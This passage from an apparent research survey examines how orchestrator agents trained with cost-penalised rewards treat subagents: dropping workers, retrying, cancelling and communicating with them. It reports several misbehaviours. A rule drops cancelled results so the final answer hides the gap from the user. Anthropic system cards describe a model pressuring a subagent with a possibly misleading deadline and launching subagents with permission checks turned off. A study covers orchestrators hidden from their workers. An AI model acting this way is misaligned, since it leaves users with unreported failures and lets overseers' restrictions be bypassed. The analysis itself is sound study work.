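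Moonshot AI tested several ways of mixing images and text in K2.5's training, but it published no comparable tests of the swarm reward. Removing $r_{\text{parallel}}$ and $r_{\text{finish}}$ one at a time would show whether each prevents the problem it was designed for. A graph of the subagents' finish rate after the extra rewards faded would show whether the orchestrator began leaving more work unfinished. The most useful evidence would be logs from before and after training that show what the orchestrator did when a subagent failed.

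Outside researchers can fill part of this gap, because Moonshot AI released the trained K2.5 model. They could give it subagents designed to fail and record how it responds. But without the version from just before PARL training, they couldn't tell whether that training had caused the responses.

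## Orchestrators trained to weigh the cost of their workers

Moonshot AI's published reward formula has no penalty for using a subagent. Other researchers have trained orchestrators to choose among ready-made models, usually called workers, that differ in ability and price, and several of them deduct from the orchestrator's reward for each call. Such an orchestrator can stop calling a worker altogether, so this research provides evidence mainly about starving. It provides little about abandonment or silent restarts, because workers finish before the run moves on and the rewards don't depend on what the orchestrator tells the user.

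### What each reward pays for

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese company Sakana AI trained an orchestrator with no penalty for the resources it used. The Conductor is a 7-billion-parameter model that writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step it chooses a worker, writes the instruction, and decides whether the worker sees earlier results. A program then carries out the plan. The reward is 0 if the program can't read the plan, 0.5 if the plan is readable but the answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. Training uses group relative policy optimisation, which rescales rewards, so once every plan is readable, 0.5 and 1 have the same effect as 0 and 1, and the reward depends only on the outcome. *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses an outcome-only reward from the start, with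 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, added a cost. Their orchestrator, Puppeteer, picks which worker acts next and sees the result before picking again. It can also end the run. Each worker combines a model with a way of reasoning, such as criticizing or summarizing, and sometimes with tools. The reward builds up backwards from the last step, $T$:

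$$R_T = r - \lambda C_T, \qquad R_t = \gamma R_{t+1} - \lambda C_t, \qquad C_t = F \log\left(1 + \frac{t}{\varphi}\right)$$

Here $r$ scores the result from 0 to 1, $F$ grows with the computing power a step uses, $\varphi$ is the maximum number of steps, and $\gamma = 0.99$ slightly discounts later rewards. Dang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. The logarithm's argument grows with each step, so each step carries a larger penalty than the one before. If $F = 1$ and $\varphi = 4$, the four steps lower the reward by about 0.022, 0.041, 0.056 and 0.069. Ignoring the discount, the last two steps are worth taking only if together they raise the expected score by more than 0.125. Puppeteer learns by REINFORCE, an older algorithm that reinforces the choices in a run in proportion to that run's reward.

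ToolOrchestra counts cost only when the team succeeds. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator with group relative policy optimisation and this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} M \cdot P & \text{if the team solves the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$M$ lists the number of calls to each tool or model, the outcome, the money spent and the time taken, the last two as negative numbers. $P$ lists how much the user cares about each. The algorithm rescales every entry of $M$ to run from 0 to 1 across the attempts at a task, so the rescaled values don't show how large a saving is. If the attempts cost between 9 and 10 cents, the cheapest gets 1 for cost and the most expensive gets 0, just as they would if the costs ranged from 9 cents to 9 dollars.

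*xRouter* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler formula of the same type, success × $(K - \lambda C)$, where $K$ is a fixed bonus. This changes when giving up is the best choice. In the earlier example of a stuck subagent, giving up was best at $\lambda = 0.3$ when the cost was subtracted whether or not the run succeeded. With xRouter's formula, $K = 1$ and only the remaining costs counted, letting the subagent continue gives an average reward of 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, which is better than giving up. Puppeteer's formula penalizes cost in failed runs too, so it favors quitting early on a task that looks hopeless.

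The most elaborate reward is in Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*. Their 7-billion-parameter orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, or milestone, plans the steps towards it and assigns each step to a worker, then repeats. Training also uses a form of group relative policy optimisation, but it calculates three separate advantages and adds them:

$$A = \lambda_{\text{perf}} A_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_{\text{cost}} A_{\text{cost}} + \lambda_{\text{comp}} A_{\text{comp}}$$

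The performance part depends on how often runs succeed after a decision. The cost part compares the costs that follow the decision with those that follow alternatives branching from the same point in the same run. The completeness part is 1 if a milestone or plan is well formed and can run, and 0 otherwise. A complete plan must name an available worker for every step, but it doesn't have to test any particular worker fairly.

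### What Puppeteer pruned

Dang and colleagues designed Puppeteer to rely less on workers that add little or use too much compute. They trained it separately with eight large models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-405B, and with six small ones of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Token use fell during training in almost every setting.

With the large models, Puppeteer saved tokens partly by ending runs sooner, so it used fewer agents per task. Its average score still rose from 0.689 to 0.773. With the small models, the number of agents per task stayed about the same, and the savings came mainly from choosing cheaper ones. The average barely moved, and two of the four tasks got worse:

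| Task, with small models | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic with large numbers) | 0.560 | 0.540 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | 0.570 | 0.630 |
| SRDD (writing software) | 0.665 | 0.627 |
| CommonGen-Hard (linking unrelated concepts) | 0.714 | 0.733 |
| Average | 0.627 | 0.632 |

Puppeteer may have given up some accuracy because its reward can be higher for a lower score if the saving is large enough. The two falls therefore don't necessarily mean that it underused helpful workers. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that removing the cost term might improve performance further. The fall on GSM-Hard is also small enough to be noise.

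Training also concentrated the work. Dang and colleagues found that communication increasingly passed through a few "hub" agents, especially with the large models, where Puppeteer favored a small group of strong agents. The main results give only totals, so they don't show each worker's share of the calls or which workers were called less. A worker might have been dropped completely, or called less often only because runs were shorter. Puppeteer therefore shows that training on cost can narrow a team, but not whether it dropped the right workers.

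### Where the calls went

ToolOrchestra has the clearest figures from before and after training, because Su and colleagues counted calls for both their orchestrator and Qwen3-8B, the model they trained it from. The table leaves out searches and code execution, and its percentages are shares of the calls to models.

| Worker | Calls per task before training | Calls per task after training |
|---|---|---|
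| GPT-5 | 6.0 (71%) | 1.6 (33%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.5 (6%) | 1.7 (35%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.4 (17%) | 1.3 (27%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.5 (6%) | 0.2 (4%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0 | 0.1 (2%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Here, training stopped the orchestrator from concentrating work on the most expensive model. Accuracy rose from 30.6% to 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and from 68.9% to 76.3% on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The average cost on these two benchmarks fell from 27.6 to 9.2 cents per task. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, success rose from 72.3% to 80.2%. Using GPT-5 less clearly didn't make the team worse overall. The two workers at the bottom of the table are harder to judge because the orchestrator hardly used them before or after training.

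E³-Orch had two workers, a cheap weak one and an expensive strong one. During training, the cheap worker's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on MATH500's mathematics problems and from 62% to 77% on GAIA, a set of research tasks. Its share fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, the household simulation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator assigns work according to its difficulty and each worker's ability and cost.

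Difficulty alone can't explain the pattern. In tests with small models as workers, E³-Orch completed 70.2% of ALFWorld tasks but only 20.5% of GAIA tasks, yet it moved work on GAIA towards the cheap worker. This shift would make sense if the strong worker also rarely succeeds on GAIA, because its extra cost would then be wasted. It would be a mistake if the orchestrator began avoiding the strong worker after a few expensive failures. Each worker's success rate on GAIA would help show which explanation is right.

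The cost reward didn't reduce accuracy in these tests. When Liu and colleagues removed it, token use rose by between 24% and 82%, and average performance fell slightly, for example from 52.3% to 50.6% in mathematics.

The Conductor, which was trained without a cost term, learned to rely mostly on its expensive workers. It could choose from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open-source models, but used the open-source models only in very specific situations. It still used an average of three steps out of a possible five, with more for programming than for multiple-choice questions. It therefore saved larger teams for harder work, but did not reserve the expensive models in the same way. Across seven benchmarks it averaged 77.3%, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, its best single worker.

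Dropping weak workers can improve the team's results. When Nielsen and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to do the Conductor's job without training, it averaged 60.0% on four benchmarks with all seven workers and 70.0% with only the strongest three. With all seven, it gave the weaker models jobs they did badly, such as checking the final answer. On several programming problems, though, GPT-5 broke the strict formatting rules when it did the final check itself, and switching to a smaller open-source model fixed the problem.

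### How work collapses onto a few workers

Collapse is an old problem in mixture-of-experts models, where a small gating network selects which experts, or sub-networks, process each token. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the gating network routes even more tokens to it. Eventually, a few experts may process nearly all the tokens while the rest stay poorly trained.

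Designers often counter this with a penalty for uneven loads. Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model from 2021, used a penalty proportional to

$$N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the gating network assigns to it. With eight equally used experts, the sum comes to 1. If one expert gets everything, it comes to 8.

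Qian and colleagues trace the idea of choosing between language models back to these gating networks, but the workers here are frozen. When an orchestrator ignores a worker, it stops receiving evidence about that worker, but the worker doesn't get worse. Equal loads would also be a poor goal, because the workers differ in ability and price from the start.

Model routers, which pick a model for each query, can collapse onto a single model without any such feedback. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) studied routers with a per-query spending limit. As the limit rose, several routers sent almost every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive of 11 models. A router with perfect knowledge of the results would have sent GPT-4 fewer than 20% of the queries. For 94.7% of the queries, equally good models were available at different prices.

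Lai and colleagues traced the problem to how routers score models. They split each score into the model's average across all queries and an adjustment for the particular query. In cases where a cheaper model was just as good, one type of router preferred the expensive model 97.6% of the time. The rate was 98.6% with the averages alone and about half with the adjustments alone. The router had mostly learned which model is good in general, and too little about which queries need it. The proposed fix favors the cheaper model only when the expected results are about equal.

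A router can also collapse onto a cheap model. In *OrcaRouter* (2026), a version with no information about the query always chose DeepSeek-chat. When the router could use the query's content, all ten models stayed in use and DeepSeek-chat handled about 32% of queries. *LLMRank* (2025) reports that its router tends to fall back on the strongest single models when it has little training data. In these cases the router collapses because it has too little information about the task, which is different from cutting off a worker because it failed.

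Prompted orchestrators can also send most of their calls to a few models. Su and colleagues gave GPT-5 four models to call, including itself, and told it to get the best results at the lowest cost. On 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it chose itself or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time. A trained orchestrator's reliance on a few models is therefore not enough to show that training caused it.

### Workers that are useful only together

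Because reinforcement learning evaluates each decision separately, it can also lead an orchestrator to drop a worker. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) studies an orchestrator that chooses which frozen worker to call and which earlier results that worker may read. The orchestrator's reward is the task score minus the cost of the calls.

Suppose calling a checking worker reduces the reward by 0.05, and raises the chance of success by 0.2 if a later worker reads the checker's output. If the orchestrator passes the output on only 10% of the time, each call changes the reward by 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.05 = −0.03 on average, so training discourages it. Always passing the output on would raise the average to 0.15, but the orchestrator can't learn this if it stops calling the checker before it learns to pass the output on.

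Liu and Xiong prove that ignoring such interactions can forfeit half of the possible improvement. Their method adds a term for each pair of decisions and accepts an update only if fresh runs show with high confidence that it helps. Removing these terms lowered accuracy by 7 to 17 percentage points on two programming benchmarks. These results support the starving explanation more directly than a fall in a worker's share of calls does, because they show one way training could reject a worker that would have been worth its cost.

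### Training with a changing pool

Randomly removing workers during training forces an orchestrator to try ones it would otherwise ignore. Nielsen and colleagues gave the Conductor a short second round of training in which each question came with a random subset of the workers. They don't say how often its favorites were missing, but if each question offered three of the seven workers, all three favorites would be missing from 4 of the 35 possible subsets, or about 11% of questions.

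After this training, the Conductor using only open-source workers beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%, and its performance with only the three strongest models didn't drop. This shows that the neglected workers could do useful work, but not that they would add anything to a team that already has the strong models. When a random subset includes one favorite, the orchestrator can still send all the work to that favorite.

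ToolOrchestra varies the available workers and their prices during training, and xRouter changes its list of models and their prices from time to time. This should discourage an orchestrator from learning that one model is always best. When Su and colleagues gave ToolOrchestra's orchestrator models it had never used, it scored 73.8% on FRAMES, compared with 34.9% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. E³-Orch improved when Liu and colleagues added a third worker after training, whereas MasRouter, an earlier system, lost 7.8 to 9.0 points when they expanded its set of workers in similar ways. An orchestrator that reads descriptions of its workers can try a worker it never saw in training, as long as the descriptions are accurate.

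### Efficiency or starving?

This can reasonably be called efficiency, because the designers asked for good results at a low price, and an orchestrator that keeps paying for workers that add little isn't following the reward. ToolOrchestra became cheaper and more accurate, and it still used GPT-5 regularly after cutting most of its calls to it. That looks like legitimately reallocating budget after giving a worker a fair attempt, rather than starving it.

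The argument holds only if the attempt is fair. Early bad luck could instead produce the hot stove effect, and three details of these systems make that more likely.

The first is the limit on how long workers can think. To save money, Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor with its workers' reasoning turned down to a minimum and their answers capped at 4,096 tokens. Under those limits, Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode scored 23.3% on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam, 12 percentage points behind Claude Sonnet 4. With generous limits it scored 72.9%, 1.4 points behind. The exam wasn't part of the Conductor's training, but the scores show that tight token limits can make a worker look much weaker than it is. The researchers chose the limits, but the orchestrator learned its preferences under them.

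In ToolOrchestra, another language model wrote each worker's description after looking at how the worker did on only ten randomly chosen tasks. A worker that succeeds 60% of the time has about a one in six chance of succeeding on four or fewer of ten tasks. Unless someone revises the description, a bad sample could make the orchestrator avoid that worker permanently.

E³-Orch's performance reward tries to account for luck, but only when at least one run succeeds. If $k$ of the $n$ runs that follow a decision succeed, the reward is the probability that the decision's true success rate exceeds that of an imaginary decision with no successes in $n$ runs. One success in one run earns 0.83, and four in four earn 0.996. With no successes, the reward is always 0.5, so choosing a worker that fails once through bad luck earns the same low reward as choosing one that fails a hundred times out of a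 hundred. Comparing alternative decisions from the same point in a run helps only while the orchestrator still sometimes chooses the unlucky worker.

ToolOrchestra's reduced use of GPT-5 looks like efficiency. It is less clear whether the same is true of the Conductor's neglect of open-source models. A 3-billion-parameter version settled on the same three workers, which suggests that the choice wasn't just luck, but it trained under the same token limits, so any bias they caused would have affected it too. There isn't enough evidence to judge Puppeteer.

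The most basic missing evidence is a record of every call during training, with the worker, task, cost and result. If Puppeteer dropped a worker after 500 calls on a representative mix of tasks, the decision was probably justified, but five calls, all on software, would be too few and too narrow to judge the worker fairly. It would also help to repeat the training from different random starting points. If each run drops a different worker, luck probably plays a large part, although this does little harm when the workers are interchangeable.

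A stronger test would bring a dropped worker back. Researchers would copy each saved run, force the orchestrator to call the worker in half of the copies, and compare the results after subtracting the cost. They would have to give the worker a normal token budget and let later workers read its output. With a success rate near 50%, reliably detecting a gain of 5 percentage points would take about 1,600 runs with the forced call and 1,600 without it. Developers would also need to repeat the test when a worker improves or its price falls.

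## Retrying, replacing and cancelling subagents that fail

Learning to avoid a worker takes many tasks, but an orchestrator also has to decide what to do when a subagent fails during the current one. In deployed products, ordinary software makes part of that decision before the orchestrator knows about the failure. The evidence on these decisions is mainly about silent restarts and abandonment. Most of it comes from fixed rules or prompted models, although researchers have trained a few orchestrators to recover from failures or to stop.

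### Restarts the model didn't choose

The simplest restarts involve no language model. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes a system whose queue reruns a job after a network timeout or a failed request to a model, up to three times, with a longer wait before each attempt. The system doesn't retry a job that failed because the user ran out of credit, since another attempt would fail too.

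Claude Code also handles some failures itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a subagent's response is cut off partway through a passage of text, Claude Code prompts the subagent to continue. If the subagent's model is unavailable and the user has listed fallback models, it switches to the first one that accepts the request. The subagent's report to the orchestrator then begins with a note about the switch.

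If these measures fail, the orchestrator learns what happened. When the subagent runs in the background, which is the default, the orchestrator receives a message with the error and the subagent's last output. It can then start a new subagent with an empty context, or resume the old one with its full history of tool calls, results and reasoning. It can also resume a subagent that reached its turn limit, whose output the software marks as partial. Resuming keeps useful work, but also any mistakes that led to the failure.

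OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, offers a similar choice. Its model can call tools to start, message, resume, wait for and close subagents, according to documentation on HexDocs, a site for software packages. In June 2026, Codex started subagents only if the user explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI's "Ultra" setting let the model delegate on its own initiative, which gives it more opportunities to replace a failed subagent.

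### What the user sees

A user of Claude Code can easily miss a subagent's failure. The failed subagent's row disappears from the display after 30 seconds, and if the orchestrator resumes the subagent, the task list shows it as running again. A user who looked away for a minute would have to rely on the orchestrator to mention the failure. An auditor could still find the failed run, because the software keeps a transcript of each subagent's work for 30 days by default.

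Codex has a batch tool that leaves less to the orchestrator. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the tool starts one worker for each row of a spreadsheet and gives each worker 1,800 seconds by default. Each worker must report exactly once. If one exits without reporting, the software writes an error into that row of the output file, so the failure is visible there whatever the model writes in its summary. By contrast, the sample script for Claude Code's workflows deletes the empty results of failed subagents.

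For ordinary subagents, Codex waits until all the requested results are available before it answers. This guards against one kind of abandonment, answering while a subagent is still working. If a subagent's action needs the user's approval and nobody is there to give it, the action fails and Codex passes the error to the parent agent.

### Cancelling a subagent and its children

In Claude Code, the orchestrator can stop a subagent and resume it later. If the user stopped the subagent, however, the orchestrator can't message it until the user resumes it. If the orchestrator tries, it gets a notice that the subagent was cancelled.

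Cancelling a subagent is more complicated when it has subagents of its own. Claude Code allows three layers of subagents by default. In an interactive session, a parent waits for its children's results before finishing. In some automated sessions, a parent can finish first, and the child reports to the main conversation instead so that its work isn't lost. Anthropic apparently doesn't specify whether cancelling a parent also stops its children. Codex avoids the problem because, by default, its subagents can't start others.

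*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) gives a manager written rules for cancelling workers that operate computers. Cancelling kills the worker's process and puts a marker in place of its result, and tasks that were waiting for that result go ahead without it. Under the rules, the manager should not cancel a worker for slow progress or a single failed click, because cancelling wastes work. It should try other approaches in parallel instead.

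These rules protect a slow worker from being cancelled too hastily, but another rule could hide the cancellation. Under it, the manager must drop the cancelled task from the inputs to the final answer so that the agent writing the answer doesn't see the marker. That agent then can't tell the user what is missing unless it finds out some other way. People wrote this rule, so an orchestrator that leaves a similar gap in a trace didn't necessarily learn to do so from its reward.

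### Five injected failures

Retrying helps only if the second attempt can avoid whatever caused the first to fail. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent that worked through a chain of calculations, each using the result of the one before. The researchers altered the prompt to simulate five kinds of failure and checked whether the final answer was exactly right.

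The study compared three policies. The first handled every step the same way, the second chose a method from keywords and other surface features of the task, and the third added automatic retries to the second. The table pools their results, with 30 runs for each kind of failure in each version of the task.

| Simulated failure | Correct answers in arithmetic | Correct answers in loan approval |
|---|---|---|
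| A tool call fails | 100% | 70% |
| The delegated task is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| Bad information enters the context | 0% | 0% |
| Subagents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed in the arithmetic version, the agent did the calculation by hand. Retrying didn't help with the last three failures because the cause was still present. The agent repeated the error, and the retry only delayed its detection.

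The loan version used the same calculations but presented them as the work of an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager. Nine of the 30 runs with a tool error now failed, compared with none before, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement on ambiguous tasks was three runs and could easily be noise, although Chen and colleagues suggest the business roles helped the agent guess what was wanted. Two other Claude models showed much the same pattern on the arithmetic version.

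Failures also did more damage in longer chains. Across the four failures other than tool errors, the average number of later stages corrupted rose from 0.93 in a three-stage chain to 4.67 in a seven-stage one. This is partly due to the task itself, since a wrong result feeds into every calculation that follows.

In a further experiment, the researchers allowed the agent to correct these errors. It recovered in 67% of runs when they also gave it the correct result from the previous stage, but in only 8% without that result, about the same as the ordinary policies. The agent could repair an error when given reliable information but could rarely detect one alone. An orchestrator that sees only a subagent's summary may also have difficulty detecting errors.

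Final answers also don't always show how much work an orchestrator could reuse after a failure. In 40 runs on another set of calculations, the model got every answer right whether or not it split the problem into steps. When it didn't split the problem, its output contained only 37% of the intermediate results. An outcome-only reward would score the two approaches equally, even though splitting the problem leaves more results to reuse if a later step fails.

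*OrchestraBench* has important limits as evidence about orchestrators. One agent played every role, and no orchestrator chose whether to wait, replace a subagent or cancel it. *OrchestraBench* put the failures in the prompt, so a retry met the same fault. The zeros therefore don't show that a new subagent with a clean context would fail. The experiment also didn't measure whether the agent reported the failure.

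### Matching the remedy to the failure

If different failures need different remedies, an orchestrator should diagnose a failure before it retries. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system that does this with fixed rules. The system classifies the failure and chooses the least resource-intensive available remedy that is likely to work. After a timeout, it waits and retries, or uses an equivalent tool. If a tool rejects its input, the system rewrites the input. If the information is out of date, it searches again. It replans the task, asks for help or gives up only when these smaller repairs fail or its recovery budget runs out.

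The main test used 100 tasks with simulated tools and randomly injected faults. The self-healing system completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for retrying alone, 93.8% for replanning from scratch and 70.1% with no recovery. It averaged 3.25 calls per task, more than retrying (2.24) but fewer than replanning (3.63).

A second test gave each method the same number of recovery attempts:

| Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
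|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Replanning | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retrying | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Diagnosing failures helped most when the system had only one attempt, so an orchestrator on a tight budget has the most to gain from finding out why a subagent failed before replacing it.

In some faults, the tool returned a plausible but wrong result with no error message. Retrying then produced an undetected wrong answer in 14.6% of runs. Self-healing did no better without a checker (17.6%), but with one it produced no undetected wrong answers. The wrong results followed fixed templates, so a checker would probably miss some errors in real work.

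Suresh Babu and Agrawal also tested the system without its log of failures and remedies. It succeeded in 99.3% of runs with injected faults, the same rate as with the log. Keeping the log therefore wouldn't raise a reward based only on outcomes, even though the log lets a person see that a restart happened.

These were failures of tools, not of subagents with half-finished work. A small test with a live model couldn't show whether retrying, replanning or self-healing was best, because all three completed every task.

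### Learning from runs that recovered

An orchestrator can also learn from examples how to recover from failures. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents ParaManager, a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator that calls other models and ordinary tools in the same way. Each call returns a result and one of four status codes: success, a badly formatted request, an error during the work, or a timeout. If a call fails, ParaManager can correct the request, change its instructions or try something else.

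Yuan and colleagues first trained ParaManager to imitate 4,470 successful runs by a larger model. They sampled eight runs per question and kept at most one, giving priority to runs that had recovered from a tool failure. Every example ended in a correct answer, so none demonstrated how to stop and report a failure that couldn't be overcome.

They then used reinforcement learning with a reward made of four parts:

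$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{diversity}} + R_{\text{efficiency}}$$

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The diversity part rewards making calls in parallel and using at least three different tools. The efficiency part depends half on the length of the run and half on the cost of its calls. The cost half stays at 1 for costs up to 8 units, then falls steadily to 0 at 16.

Suppose a run has already cost 8 units and replacing a failed call would cost 2 more. The cost half falls from 1 to 0.75, which lowers the total reward by 0.125. If nothing else changes, replacing the call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. The reward doesn't depend on whether the orchestrator tells the user about the failed call.

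ParaManager averaged 70.5% across eight benchmarks, compared with 63.4% after imitation alone and 66.2% for ToolOrchestra's orchestrator. When Yuan and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the model drifted towards answering without calling anything. They attribute this to frequent failures in early calls, which left the model few successes to learn from. This resembles starving, because the orchestrator stopped delegating before it had learned to write usable requests.

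The main results don't separate the effect of the recovery examples from that of the other examples. ParaManager is therefore evidence that developers can include recovery in training, but not that the recovery examples caused the improvement.

### Letting a subagent ask for help

All these systems respond after something has failed. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a subagent pause at any point and report a problem to the orchestrator. (This is not the Feng group that studied when models admit failure.) The subagent describes its progress, requests a specific change and gives supporting evidence. The orchestrator can then revise the subagent's task, context, tools or budget, or stop it. A revised subagent continues from where it paused.

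The advantage is greatest on long assignments. Suppose a problem is equally likely to arise at any point in a run of $H$ steps, and the orchestrator can intervene only at the end. The chance that it intervenes within $\delta$ steps of the problem is

$$\Pr(\text{delay} \le \delta) = \frac{\delta}{H}$$

for any $\delta$ up to $H$. If the run takes 50 steps and a fix has to come within 5, the orchestrator is in time only 10% of the time.

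In one experiment, Feng and colleagues took a tool away from a subagent partway through its task. When subagents could ask for help, they recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. The researchers also had the orchestrator check in every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent checks led to more recoveries but cost more, and they sometimes interrupted work that was going well.

Requests for help also became training data for the orchestrator. After each message from a subagent, the model judged whether an earlier decision by the orchestrator had caused the problem. An unclear assignment would count against the orchestrator, but a user's change of plan would not. If the orchestrator was at fault, the model wrote a hint about what it should have done. Training then minimized

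$$-R\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \beta \sum_{t \in F} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, h_t)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the final reward, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the orchestrator's decision $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $h_t$ is the hint, $F$ is the set of decisions at fault, and $\beta$ is a weight. The first term reinforces the decisions in successful runs. The second makes the orchestrator act more as it would have with the hint.

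Feng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter orchestrator in this way, starting from a version trained to imitate expert runs. The table shows its success rates on GAIA and on GAIA2, which simulates an assistant's work in a changing environment.

| Training | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Imitation, then outcomes only | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Imitation, then feedback only | 75.8% | 46.1% |
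| Imitation, then both | 77.9% | 49.2% |

This is the most direct evidence here that training can correct how an orchestrator treats its subagents. If the orchestrator withholds a necessary tool or sets too small a budget, the subagent can ask for more, and the request becomes a reason to delegate differently next time. This works against giving subagents too few resources and misleading them by omission, but less well against a false deadline, because a subagent that believes the deadline has no reason to complain. The orchestrator's own model also decides who was at fault, so any bias in its judgment affects the training.

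### Training the decision to stop

In a survey dated May 4, 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. Runs in the surveyed systems ended when an outside check found the right answer or when they reached a fixed limit. Zhang suggested adding a stop action and training it with a cost-adjusted reward.

ParaManager, which is in the survey, and Puppeteer's orchestrator can both choose when to end a run. ParaManager's reward falls if the run gets too long or expensive, and Puppeteer's falls with each extra step. Both therefore get some training in when to stop, though neither has a separate reward for it.

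Later work addresses stopping more directly. *Orchestra-o1* (June 2026) lists stopping among the decisions an orchestrator can learn. In November, Liu and Xiong described a scheme almost identical to Zhang's proposal, in which each call to a worker lowers the reward by its cost, and an explicit stop action ends the run and earns the task reward.

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (July 2026) trains a separate controller to decide when to stop a run early. On each training question, the system lets every agent finish, then works out for each point in the run whether stopping there would have saved time without losing accuracy. It needs the full run because stopping early would leave no record of what the remaining agents would have done. The controller learns to predict whether stopping is worthwhile from how far the run has progressed, how well the agents agree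 and how hard the question seems. However, if the early agents agree on a wrong answer, the controller might stop the run before another agent can correct them.

These methods are mostly for deciding whether to end a run or skip further calls, not whether to cancel one subagent while the rest of the team continues. Feng and colleagues come closest to training an orchestrator to cancel individual subagents. Their orchestrator can stop a subagent that has asked for help, and the outcome reward covers that choice. Their main results don't show how often the orchestrator did this or whether it was right to.

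## What orchestrators tell subagents and what they believe from them

Whether an orchestrator retries, replaces or cancels a subagent depends on what it believes about the subagent's work, and the subagent's chance of success depends on what the orchestrator told it. The evidence on both is mainly about orchestrators misleading subagents or judging them unfairly, which could lead to starving them. It has almost no bearing on silent restarts or abandonment. All of it comes from ready-made models prompted by researchers or users, so it shows how orchestrators behave but not what they learn from an outcome reward.

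### What Anthropic's staff noticed

The most direct observations come from ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, includes comments from employees who used the model for programming. Some found the model "disrespectful" when it assigned tasks to subagents. Its commands could seem dismissive, and it sometimes explained trivial points at length while leaving out context the subagent needed.

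The omissions can be misleading, though the rudeness isn't. Anthropic noticed a similar habit in the notes the model left for people, which often mentioned details the reader wouldn't know. The omissions may therefore come from a general failure to consider what the reader knows, rather than anything specific to subagents.

One message resembled the false deadline in the earlier example. While fixing faulty software for running several agents, the model told a subagent that speed mattered because it "might die". Another subagent had apparently stopped working before this. The model later described its warnings as accurate but wrong in tone, and thought that this one had probably triggered what happened next, which Anthropic doesn't describe. The message was true but alarming if the software was about to cut the subagent off, and misleading if the model had no reason to expect that. An auditor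 with the full trace could check what had stopped the other subagent.

Anthropic suggests the model may write curt commands because they are efficient. If so, an outcome reward could reinforce them, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

The staff also saw the model notice incorrect information from a subagent, work out why the subagent had made the mistake, and fix the cause instead of retrying. Testers who knew earlier models said those models would acknowledge such a mistake and then immediately repeat it. These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how many wrong results the model accepted.

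Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of a later model, reports that the model launched subagents with their permission checks turned off in fewer than one case in 10,000. This means an orchestrator can use a subagent to get around a restriction, which is a separate problem from the four behaviors. Anthropic also says its automated behavioral audit doesn't cover multi-agent scenarios, so a good audit score is weak evidence that a model treats its subagents well.

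### Workers who don't know they have a manager

An orchestrator could also mislead its workers about whether it exists. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, ran 365 simulations to see what happens when a group's coordinator is hidden. Each simulation had five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with different names and personalities.

Fukui compared three kinds of group. In one, a leader summarized the discussion at set points under its own name. In another, a hidden orchestrator did this, but its edits appeared to the workers as automatic notices that team policy had changed. The workers' prompts called them equal team members and didn't mention an orchestrator. The third kind had no leader. In half the conditions, every agent also received a long list of ethical rules.

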